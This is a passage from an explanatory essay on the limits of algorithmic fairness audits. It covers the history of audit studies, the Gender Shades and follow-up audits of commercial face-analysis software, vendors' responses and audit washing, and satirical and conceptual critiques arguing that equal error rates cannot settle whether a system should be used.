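# What algorithmic audits cannot settle, and how they can harm the people they are meant to protect

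## What an algorithmic audit is and what the dispute is about

An algorithmic audit is an independent assessment of an automated system against stated expectations, which an auditor makes in order to hold someone accountable for how the system behaves. The systems include software that ranks job applicants, searches police photographs for a face, scores patients for extra care or picks out welfare claims for investigation. The usual expectation is that a system should work equally well for different groups of people, such as women and men. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that audited such systems or discussed the practice. Journalists, regulators, campaign groups, law firms and consultancies carry out audits too. Laws in New York City, California and the European Union now call for audits or related assessments, as Goyal,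 Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Few people doubt that auditors have uncovered serious faults. The dispute is about whether a system that passes an audit is therefore fit for use, and whether an audit can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off.

The definition above follows Birhane and colleagues. The auditor must work independently of the engineers who built the system, though both may have the same employer. The audit must examine a particular system, or a stand-in for one in real use. A study that measures fairness in the abstract, with no expectation that anyone will be held accountable for the result, does not count as an audit.

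### An invented example

Suppose a company sells landlords a program that reads rental applications and flags applicants who seem likely to fall behind on rent. A tenants' association hears from migrants with steady jobs who keep getting turned down, and asks an auditor to examine the program.

The auditor first chooses a question: among people who do pay their rent, does the program flag migrants more often than native-born applicants? Then, before any testing, the auditor writes down the standard that the two groups' error rates should differ by no more than two percentage points.

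To test the program, the auditor gathers the old applications of 800 former tenants who all paid in full. These applications form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with known right answers. Here the right answer is always "no flag", so every flag is a false positive, meaning a person the system wrongly picks out. The auditor runs the applications through the program and counts the flags.

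| Group | Tenants | Wrong flags | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born, under 30 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Native-born, 30 and over | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Migrant, under 30 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Migrant, 30 and over | 300 | 30 | 10% |

Across all ages, the program has an error rate of 5% for native-born tenants and 15% for migrants. The performance gap, the difference in accuracy or error rate between the groups a system serves best and worst, is therefore 10 percentage points. Splitting the tenants by age as well widens the gap to 25 points, because the error rate is much higher for young migrants than for older ones. Young migrants are an intersectional group, meaning a group defined by several characteristics at once, and an auditor who looked only at birthplace would have missed their high error rate.

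Finally, the auditor writes a report that names the product and gives the method and figures. The auditor sends it to the vendor, the housing regulator and a newspaper, and asks the vendor to correct or withdraw the program. Birhane and colleagues describe the same sequence in general terms. Auditors discover a possible harm, identify a standard, analyse performance, then communicate the result and press for action.

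All of these figures depend on choices the auditor made early on. The benchmark contains only people whom some landlord had accepted, since nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have paid. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) make the general point in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that a measured gap depends on the mix of people in the test data and may grow or vanish when a different mix applies. The auditor also looked only for the harm that the association had reported. If the program misreads disability benefits as unstable income, the table will not show it. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) recount a real case of this kind in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. A product team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

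### Who audits, and what they can see

An audit is internal if the organisation that builds or uses the system carries it out, and external if outsiders do. Consultants hired by the vendor are harder to classify. Birhane and colleagues count them as internal because they have a contract with the company being audited, while *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people would call them a "third party". The label matters less than who pays the auditor and who decides what to publish.

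Internal auditors can usually see the code, the data and the records of how engineers designed the system, but they tend to aim to limit the company's liability, and the public seldom sees their results. External auditors choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they often struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate against them.

Many outsiders have only black-box access, which means they can send a system inputs and see its outputs, but not its code, data or design records. This access was enough for the tenancy auditor. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such testing can mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to those cases alone.

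How much access to a system's internals matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and varied what the auditor had to work with. More test data and computing power improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than access to the internals did. That access was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the answers. The classifiers had only five input features each, so the results are only a guide, but they suggest that black-box testing can measure a gap reasonably well as long as the vendor is honest.

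### Where the method comes from

Algorithmic auditing takes its name and part of its method from audit studies in the social sciences, in which matched testers who differ in race or sex apply for the same flat or job. Vecchione and colleagues trace these studies to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to document discrimination. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the organisations had to rely on persuasion, which required evidence. In "community self-surveys", residents organised the research and conducted the interviews themselves, with training from researchers. Some groups later met the businesses they had audited to discuss the findings. In the 1970s, the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits with community groups and local researchers. The results showed discrimination against Black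 renters and home buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

Later studies tightened the controls. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes one by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. They went in pairs that differed in race or gender, followed a script, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. The final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to White men. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan then replaced testers with fictitious résumés, which they sent in response to job advertisements. The résumés were identical except for the name, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, an advantage equal to about eight extra years of experience.

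Vecchione and colleagues argue that with this gain in rigour, the people who faced discrimination lost their part in designing and carrying out the research. Partnerships with communities took time and money and did little for academic careers, while résumé studies let a few researchers test a whole labour market from their desks. The studies also covered less of the hiring process. In a review of more than 100 hiring studies, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. And where researchers sent the matched résumés to different employers, they could measure discrimination across the market but could not identify which employers practised it.

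Auditors of algorithms avoid that last difficulty, since they usually test one identifiable product. The parallel is closer on the loss of community involvement. Birhane and colleagues found that academic audits of products, models and algorithms often went ahead without the people affected, and that only 14% of their abstracts contained the word "accountability". Counting words in abstracts is a crude measure, but the result agrees with their reading of the papers. These findings bear on who decides what auditors measure and whether anyone will act on the results, not on whether the measurements are correct.

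### Three separate claims

People who argue about audits often fail to distinguish three claims that each need their own evidence: that auditors find measurable unfairness, that a system becomes acceptable once its owner removes the unfairness they found, and that auditing can itself do harm.

There is strong evidence that auditors find measurable unfairness. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms in public use, 21 of them mainly about discrimination, and concluded that harms already exist in working systems. The review establishes that the problem is real, but it cannot show how common the harms are, because researchers tend to pick systems they already suspect and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

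Closing the gap does not settle whether a system is acceptable. If the tenancy vendor retrained its program until the error rate was 5% in every group, reliable young migrants would be better off. But the new figures would not settle whether landlords should refuse people a home because of a prediction, how the vendor obtained tenants' payment histories, or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. *Testing discrimination in practice* explicitly warns against treating a passed fairness test as a certificate that the system is fair. Researchers who build audit tools mostly agree. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes its own tool as "a measurement tool, not a solution to algorithmic harm".

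Hardly anyone in the research literature defends the claim outright, but companies rely on it when they answer a different objection with a good test result. Clearview AI, which sells face search, advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a civil liberties group's test method. Raji and colleagues point out that this figure did not answer the legal and ethical objections to how the company had obtained its pictures of faces.

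The claim that auditing can do harm rests largely on what critics call audit washing, which means using an inadequate audit to give a system credit it has not earned. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Tréhu, 2022), published by the German Marshall Fund, gives an example from privacy regulation. Google submitted an outside assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though several courts had ruled against the company during the period it covered, and some of the cases suggested that Google had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessors were checking Google against its own goals, which is a weaker test than an audit against an outside standard. This is evidence of false assurance, but it does not show that the assurance harmed anyone. Showing that would require evidence that, for instance, a buyer adopted a faulty system or a regulator left it alone because of the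 audit.

An audit might also do damage by lending respectability to a tool that has no sound basis and perhaps should not exist. Goodman and Tréhu raise this risk of checking such tools for bias too. The testing can also intrude on people. The tenancy auditor had to find out which of 800 tenants were migrants, and somebody now holds that list. General accounts mostly describe such harms as possibilities. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, write that current approaches "can be actively harmful", and Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, write that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify and may make bias worse. We have to look at particular cases to find out whether an audit has hurt someone.

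### Why people defend audits and why others distrust them

The case for audits is that they can detect patterns that individuals cannot. A rejected tenant sees only one refusal, which could be bad luck or part of a pattern. An auditor with 800 applications can tell which, and can repeat the test later to check whether a promised fix worked.

Published results also put pressure on companies and governments. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigators with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums, and the recall or redesign of algorithms. The best-known examples are the audits of commercial face-analysis software between 2018 and 2020. Birhane and colleagues report that work by Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, led to the reversal of an algorithm for grading school-leaving exams and a halt to another that the Home Office used to sort visa applications.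 Lawmakers can also make audits compulsory, as New York City did when it required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Supporters who concede that today's audits are uneven point to financial auditing, which began in the nineteenth century with no common standards or qualifications and became an established institution only after legislation that followed the 1929 crash.

People distrust audits partly because a company that pays for one can steer the auditors towards faults that are easy to measure and repair. Raji and colleagues note that critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software firm HireVue of promoting a narrow concern with fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product works at all.

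The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, objects more broadly that audits take up time legislators and campaigners could spend on outright prohibitions or on addressing technology companies' power. It argues that these companies, which now build and even license their own audit tools, welcome rules that require inspection and paperwork because they can absorb the cost, while prohibitions would cost them more. It also argues that audits place the burden of proving harm on those with the fewest resources.

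The two camps overlap a good deal. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote several of the studies that document what outside auditors have achieved and several that warn against relying on audits, and the AI Now Institute itself calls independent audits pivotal in rallying opposition to harmful systems. The camps differ mainly over whether audits help bring about stricter rules or substitute for them. The institute has good evidence that companies prefer audits to bans, but it is much harder to show that legislators would have passed the bans if audits had not been available.

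## Public audits of commercial face-analysis software

Between 2017 and 2019, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini and several collaborators tested commercial face-analysis software three times. The first two tests are among the best evidence that outside auditors can get companies to improve a product. After the third, the auditors described how audits like theirs could mislead lawmakers or harm the people in the test photographs.

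Face analysis estimates a person's traits from a picture, such as gender, age or whether the person is smiling. Face recognition instead matches a face to a particular individual. Companies sell both through an application programming interface (API), an online service that takes photographs from software developers and returns answers. The auditors could therefore pose as ordinary developers and work with only black-box access.

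### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification, in which software labels a face as male or female, in products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. The audit was clearly external for IBM and Megvii, but less clearly so for Microsoft, because Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.

Existing benchmarks were of little use for the purpose. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the 500 public figures pictured in one benchmark the US government had released, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

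Buolamwini and Gebru built a benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race because people of the same race can look very different and racial categories vary between countries.

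The table gives the percentage of each group that the software misclassified in spring 2017.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which a vendor could have presented as good enough to sell. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, breaks the results down further by skin type and reports error rates as high as 47% for some women, where random guessing would give 50%.

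Image quality might have explained the difference, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. "Gender Shades" tests this by separately analyzing the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and a resolution comparable to the European ones. In this subset, Microsoft's software made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The subset included few lighter-skinned women, so the perfect score for that group means little. The contrast between darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men is harder to dismiss because each group had more than 150 people.

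That contrast also suggests that skin colour was not the whole cause. Buolamwini and Gebru thought darker skin might be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the software's training images. Because they had only black-box access, they could show which people the products failed but could not determine why.

### The second test

The auditors next followed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw warn the vendor before they tell the public. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. They named several competitors at once so that a company that ignored its result would risk falling behind the others.

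*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits. It added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The table shows each product's performance gap in percentage points.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
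| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower than before. Overall error also fell, and the software did not become less accurate for any group. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every product.

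The comparison with Amazon and Kairos cannot show whether the audit caused the improvement, because nobody tested those two companies' software on the portraits in 2017. It may have been improving at the same pace from a worse starting point. The companies' announcements are more direct evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions, and IBM's appeared only 66 days after the auditors sent out the paper. That is probably not a coincidence, though the audit may have sped up work already under way.

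IBM's case also shows how much an error rate can depend on which answers are counted. The company ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM counted only answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's software had given darker-skinned women lower confidence scores than the other groups, so the cut-off probably removed many of the faces that were hardest to classify from the company's calculation.

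### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied the day after the second study became public. Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

One complaint was that the auditors had tested an outdated version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. Wood described an internal test of the new version on more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups, which found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. The post gave no error rates, so readers could not judge how large a difference Amazon would have considered significant. The auditors' third study later found a small gap as well, which suggests that Amazon was right about the new version. The August result could still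 have been right about the version customers were using then.

AWS also objected that the auditors had not disclosed their confidence threshold, and said it advised police to rely only on face matches scoring at least 99%. But a sheriff's office in Washington County that used Amazon's software told a journalist that it neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

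The strongest objection was that gender classification and face recognition are different technologies. A product that is bad at telling women from men may still be good at matching a suspect to a photograph, and Amazon reported that its matching software made no false matches at the recommended threshold when it compared parliamentary portraits with a million faces. It was therefore a mistake to read the audit as a measurement of police face searches. But by the same reasoning, closing the gap in gender classification is no reason to trust the matching software.

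Some of the audit's defenders cared less about its figures than about who was buying the software. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that 26 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS, rejected Amazon's criticisms and asked it to stop selling the software to police. Buolamwini began her rebuttal by pointing out that even very accurate software can be abused.

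### New tasks and new faces

The first two studies had covered one task. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested the same products on others. Buolamwini was again a co-author. Four of the six authors worked at Google, which had no product in the test.

The team built a benchmark called CelebSET from photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the same four groups of darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. Each celebrity appears in ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures, which makes 400 photographs per group and 1,600 in all. In October 2019 the team ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. The team tested the products on detecting the face, classifying its gender, estimating the person's age to within eight years, identifying the celebrity and detecting whether the person was smiling.

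The figures below are again performance gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the only task on which auditors had publicly tested them. Clarifai's gap on that task was about as large as Microsoft's had been in 2017. On age, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of more than 29 points. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women for gender and age, but worst on lighter-skinned men for smiles.

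Raji and colleagues concluded that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested. This is a kind of overfitting, which in machine learning means that a system does well on the cases used to develop or judge it but badly on others. A company can overfit to the task in an audit, as Raji and colleagues suspected here, or to the particular photographs.

### Do companies repair only what auditors test?

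The gender result looks solid for Microsoft and Amazon. In a group of 400 photographs, each error lowers accuracy by 0.25 percentage points, and Microsoft's software misclassified only one of 1,600 pictures. The pictures were new, so Microsoft had evidently done more than tune its software to 1,270 parliamentary portraits. But celebrities are an easy case, because their photographs are all over the internet and may well have been in the companies' training data.

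The exact size of the larger gaps is uncertain because the 400 photographs in each group show only 20 people, and software that misreads a face once will often misread it again. Clarifai's gap of 19.10 points is about 76 photographs, roughly the gap that would result if the software misread four of the 20 darker-skinned women in every picture. A different 20 women might have produced a noticeably different figure. The direction of the result is more credible than its exact size, because *Gender Shades* had found the same pattern in three other products using photographs of far more people.

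Age is harder to interpret. The darker-skinned women in CelebSET were 37 on average, the lighter-skinned women 32, the lighter-skinned men 39 and the darker-skinned men 41. The team acknowledged that if software judges some ages better than others, age could account for part of a gap between groups. Average age probably does not explain Amazon's result, since the group its software served best (lighter-skinned men) and the group it served worst (darker-skinned women) were only two years apart on average. The recorded ages may also be wrong. The team calculated them from the date each picture was uploaded, so a person in an old photograph would be recorded as older than they were when it was taken.

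The tasks also differ in difficulty. Microsoft and Amazon classified gender correctly in more than 99.7% of the photographs, which leaves almost no room for a gap. On age they were right only 74% and 58% of the time. Some gaps were small on tasks that no earlier audit had covered. Amazon and Clarifai both found more than 99% of faces, with gaps below one percentage point. Clarifai also had the smallest gap on smiles, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have ranked it first, but the gap was small because the software was poor for everyone. It was right 56% of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time because half the celebrities were smiling.

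*Saving Face* treats Amazon's improvement in gender classification as a response to its audit, but AWS dated its improvements to November 2018, two months before the second study became public. The study's publication therefore cannot have prompted them. The publicity around *Gender Shades* might have, as might a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which the software falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots.

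The study most lacks an earlier measurement of the other tasks. Nobody ran CelebSET in 2017, so Microsoft and Amazon may have halved their age gaps since then or never looked at them. The study also cannot establish what motivates companies in general, because it covers only three, and the one that was unaudited differs from the other two in many ways. It does support a more modest conclusion that is important for anyone buying such software, which is that a company can almost eliminate the gap on the audited task while the same product still has large gaps on others.

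### Problems in the auditors' own work

*Saving Face* uses CelebSET as a case study of what can go wrong in an audit, and the first of its five concerns is the test's narrow scope. Auditors who concentrate on one task and a few groups can apply more pressure, but they leave other people out. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not log in to start work because face-analysis software failed. A benchmark that sorts everyone into men and women cannot detect that problem. Raji and colleagues also worry that auditing a task makes it look legitimate, even though gender classification can hurt people when it is correct.

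A test of outcomes also reveals little about how a company built its product. "Saving Face" examined which celebrities each company's software could name. About 75% of the people on Clarifai's list were White and 8% were Black. For Microsoft, the figures were 37% and 21%, estimated from a dataset the company had released. Amazon did not publish its list. CelebSET contains equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned people by design, so the accuracy scores don't show whom the developers considered famous enough to include. The paper recommends that auditors also examine procedures and documents, citing research on tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where companies complied better when auditors reviewed their internal practices as well as their accounts. It has no comparable evidence about software companies.

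The third concern is privacy. A benchmark needs enough people from each group, so groups that are scarce in the source have to supply a larger share of their pictures. CelebSET came from a film-industry dataset in which 82% of the images showed White people and 7% showed Black people. The CelebSET paper says that a picture of a Black person was twice as likely to end up in the benchmark, but its counts imply that the chance was roughly eleven times higher, with 800 pictures drawn from about 30,000 of Black people and 800 from about 339,000 of White people. None of the celebrities had consented to this use. The paper does not report any misuse of the pictures, so the harm here is an unequal risk rather than a documented injury.

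Dividing people into four groups also oversimplifies how disadvantage works. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality to describe how several forms of disadvantage combine to produce experiences that none of them produces alone. An audit reduces this to a few categories. The CelebSET team based its categories on ethnicity labels from celebrity fan sites and checked them against examples of skin type, but type III could fall into either the lighter or the darker category. Any division also leaves out some differences. A company could equalise its results across CelebSET's four groups and still do badly on older people, and the benchmark contains too few children to measure performance on them.

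Finally, openness can defeat an audit. Auditors need to publish their methods so that others can check them, but a company that knows where the photographs came from can train its software on them. The source of CelebSET's photographs was already public, so its creators expected the benchmark to become obsolete.

Companies can also make their products harder to test. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing* included it. Raji and colleagues cite IBM's release notes and Kairos's price list, which show that these changes happened but not that the audits caused them. A withdrawal can be a success if it stops developers from using a faulty product, but large customers may go on using the software where auditors can't test it. Buolamwini told Congress that some vendors were responding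 to criticism by making research harder, and that auditors might face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

Access has narrowed since then, partly for reasons that many critics of face recognition would welcome. In 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to its face-recognition functions, as it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The auditors have also restricted access to their own material. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits because European data-protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It planned to release only the outputs of the companies' software from the 2018 study, which other researchers could reanalyse but could not use to test a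 new product.

### What a good result can justify

In 2020, several bills in the United States and Britain proposed restricting face-analysis software. Some of the proposals and their supporting documents recommended using results like those of *Gender Shades* to decide whether a product should be accredited or fall under a moratorium. Raji and colleagues argued against this, writing that an audit can help "to stall or halt deployment" but cannot by itself justify putting a system into use. They described CelebSET as "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over".

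The reasoning is that if software misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women, that is enough reason not to use it on them, whatever its other merits. A perfect score, however, rules out only that fault on the task tested.

It is hard to say how long a bad audit result can hold a product back. Microsoft and Megvii nearly closed the gaps in their error rates within months, and once a company has done that, an objection based on error rates loses most of its force. Campaigners who want a ban therefore need arguments that still apply after the errors are fixed. In her testimony, Buolamwini cited the errors but also said that face-based tools could be abused "regardless of accuracy", and she called for a moratorium on police use until regulations were in place.

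Defenders of public audits can reply that the auditors were too hard on themselves. Large improvements in three major companies' products followed the work of two small academic teams that had no legal powers and no access to the companies' code, and the people those products had served worst gained the most. Waiting for a complete audit of every task, group and internal procedure would have left the 2017 versions on sale for longer. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks such audits are useless, but it does not answer the narrower point that a good score should not be treated as permission to use the software. The studies also did not measure how the improvements affected people outside the test.

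Civil rights groups and shareholders also cited *Gender Shades* when they pressed Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. The Algorithmic Justice League says these decisions followed the police murder of George Floyd and growing opposition to surveillance, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

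In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the tools that inferred gender, age, smiles and emotional states from a face, including the gender classifier it had repaired. It explained that access to such predictions could expose people to "stereotyping, discrimination, or unfair denial of services". Microsoft said existing customers had until the end of June 2023 to stop using the tools.

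## Systems that do harm even when they are accurate

Microsoft withdrew a gender classifier that it had already repaired, which suggests that people can have good reason to object to a system whatever its error rates. Three years earlier, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) had taken that idea to an extreme in *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire in the form of a research article. They pose as researchers who help a company audit a system that turns old people into food.

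### A satirical audit

The fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, grinds elderly people into a nutritious slurry. It began with volunteers, whose families it paid, but too few came forward, so it built a system to find more people. The system searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, uses software to pick out those who look older than 60 in their photographs, and sends drones to collect them. Focus groups disliked the plan, so the company asks the researchers for help. The researchers apply a set of principles popular in the field at the time, under which an algorithm should be fair, accountable and transparent.

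To check fairness, the researchers gather 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, who have consented through their employment contracts. They find that the system selects White cisgender men (men whose gender matches the sex assigned at birth) more often than any other group. It rarely selects transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned at birth, or non-binary people, who do not fit the categories of man and woman. In response, the company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, especially women, transgender people and people of colour. The table shows the percentage of people in each of four groups that the system selected for mulching.

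| Group | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| White cisgender women | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| African-American transgender women | 1.9 | 49.1 |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7 | 47.0 |

After the correction, the rates for all 30 groups in the paper lie between 41.2% and 56.9%. The engineers closed the gap by raising the rate for everyone else, without lowering it for White cisgender men. If the 30 groups were the same size, the share of people selected would have risen from 9% to about 50%. An auditor who looked only at differences between groups would record a great improvement.

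The researchers then address accountability. The drone now gives each person ten seconds to object and connects those who do to customer services. Relatives receive the serial numbers of the food products and have 30 days to appeal. If they think the company made a mistake, it offers them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the factors behind its decision, such as how many birthday cards the person received. The company also puts up warning signs, promises not to sue outside auditors and opens a website where people can try the system on their own photographs.

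The fictional company provides the appeals, explanations, public notice and access for outside researchers that critics of real systems ask for, and it goes on killing people. Near the end, the fictional researchers imagine a critic saying that they have treated a moral question as a fault in the data. The critic also says that by working with the company the researchers are "legitimising their actions with the stamp of scientific approval", and they reply that they are only researchers.

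### The argument in the satire

Keyes and colleagues do not set out their argument formally, but it can take this form:

1. In a fairness audit, the auditor compares how a system treats different groups.
2. A practice can wrong everyone it affects, and wrong every group to the same degree.
3. A comparison between groups will not reveal a wrong that is the same in every group.
4. Therefore, a system can pass a fairness audit even though the practice it serves is impermissible.

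The first premise still describes the usual method. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) explains that practitioners typically pick a measure of the difference between groups, calculate it on a test set and compare the result with a fixed threshold. Ferrara criticises this method because chance alone can produce large differences when groups are small, and because a model can reach equal outcomes by unequal reasoning. Better statistics would correct the first fault, and closer inspection of the model would correct the second. But even a more reliable comparison of mulching rates would not show whether anyone should be mulched.

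Hardly anyone would dispute the second premise in the case of mulching, but *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives a real example that is more open to dispute. American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Most of the debate that followed was about this gap. Narayanan asks whether, if ProPublica had found no gap, it would be just to jail people before trial because of a prediction. Some legal theorists think it would not, because the state would be locking people up for crimes they have not committed and failing to treat them as responsible for their own choices. Narayanan does not take a side, but the example shows that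 equal error rates could not settle the question.

The argument is valid, but it does not show that any real system resembles mulching, or that real audits prolong bad practices. The satire works because everyone already agrees that companies should not kill people for food. People disagree about pretrial detention, and the satire gives them no way to resolve that disagreement. In the story, the audit plainly does harm, since the company selects far more people after it. For real audits, Narayanan notes that many scholars believe small improvements can hold back deeper reform, but concedes that this "is hard to test empirically". He also credits concern about bias with some real changes. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening program because of gender bias, and a British police force changed a risk-assessment tool after objections that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

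The argument applies only to audits that take the system's purpose as given, though that includes most fairness audits. An auditor can also test expectations other than equality between groups. If the auditor of the mulching system had started from the expectation that nobody should be killed without their consent, the system would have failed the audit before anyone collected a photograph.

### Testing software apart from its setting

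Auditors may leave out a system's purpose because of how computer scientists learn to think. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out that students learn to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, which makes it possible to reuse the same program in many places. But they argue that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court or a workplace, and the software is only one part of it.

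One example is software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A developer might guarantee that if a court uses certain cut-offs, the racial difference in treatment will stay below some level. But judges generally receive the score as a recommendation. If they follow it for some defendants and override it for others, the guarantee no longer applies to the actual decisions about who goes to jail.

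After Kentucky introduced risk scores, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, according to research that Narayanan cites. This happened because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient about bail than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. An auditor who tested only the scores would have missed the difference.

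A new tool can also change what an institution tries to achieve. Courts sentence people for several reasons, including punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation. A risk score measures only how dangerous someone is likely to be, and Selbst and colleagues worry that judges who see the score every day may give that danger more weight than the other reasons for a sentence. They present no evidence that this has happened.

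They also argue that people who start with the software and gradually take more of its setting into account never ask whether anyone should build it. They recommend asking that first. For pretrial detention, this means comparing a risk score with other policies, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes unless there is a particular reason to hold them. A developer who began with the score would treat the number of people a court wants to assess as fixed, although the other policy might make most assessments unnecessary.

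Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that equal error rates may not amount to equal treatment. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of rich people and 5% of poor people. The rich are more likely to have the time and money to contest the decision, so a larger share of the poor are left with a lasting penalty. An auditor could detect this by following people after the decision, but not by comparing the system's outputs.

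Hoffmann traces such oversights to habits of American antidiscrimination law. Courts have tended to look for a particular culprit, and researchers look for bad data or a bad algorithm, which leaves out wider social causes. Both also concentrate on rights, opportunities and resources. This makes it hard to account for an insult to someone's dignity, such as the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls". It is also less clear how a company could repair that kind of harm than how it could repay lost money.

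Hoffmann's argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how much harm fairness audits miss. She says the limits she describes are not absolute. Her examples suggest that auditors could measure some of the missed harms by following people for longer. To assess the others, auditors would have to decide what respect for a person demands, which they could not learn from a larger dataset.

### When a correct prediction leads to a bad decision

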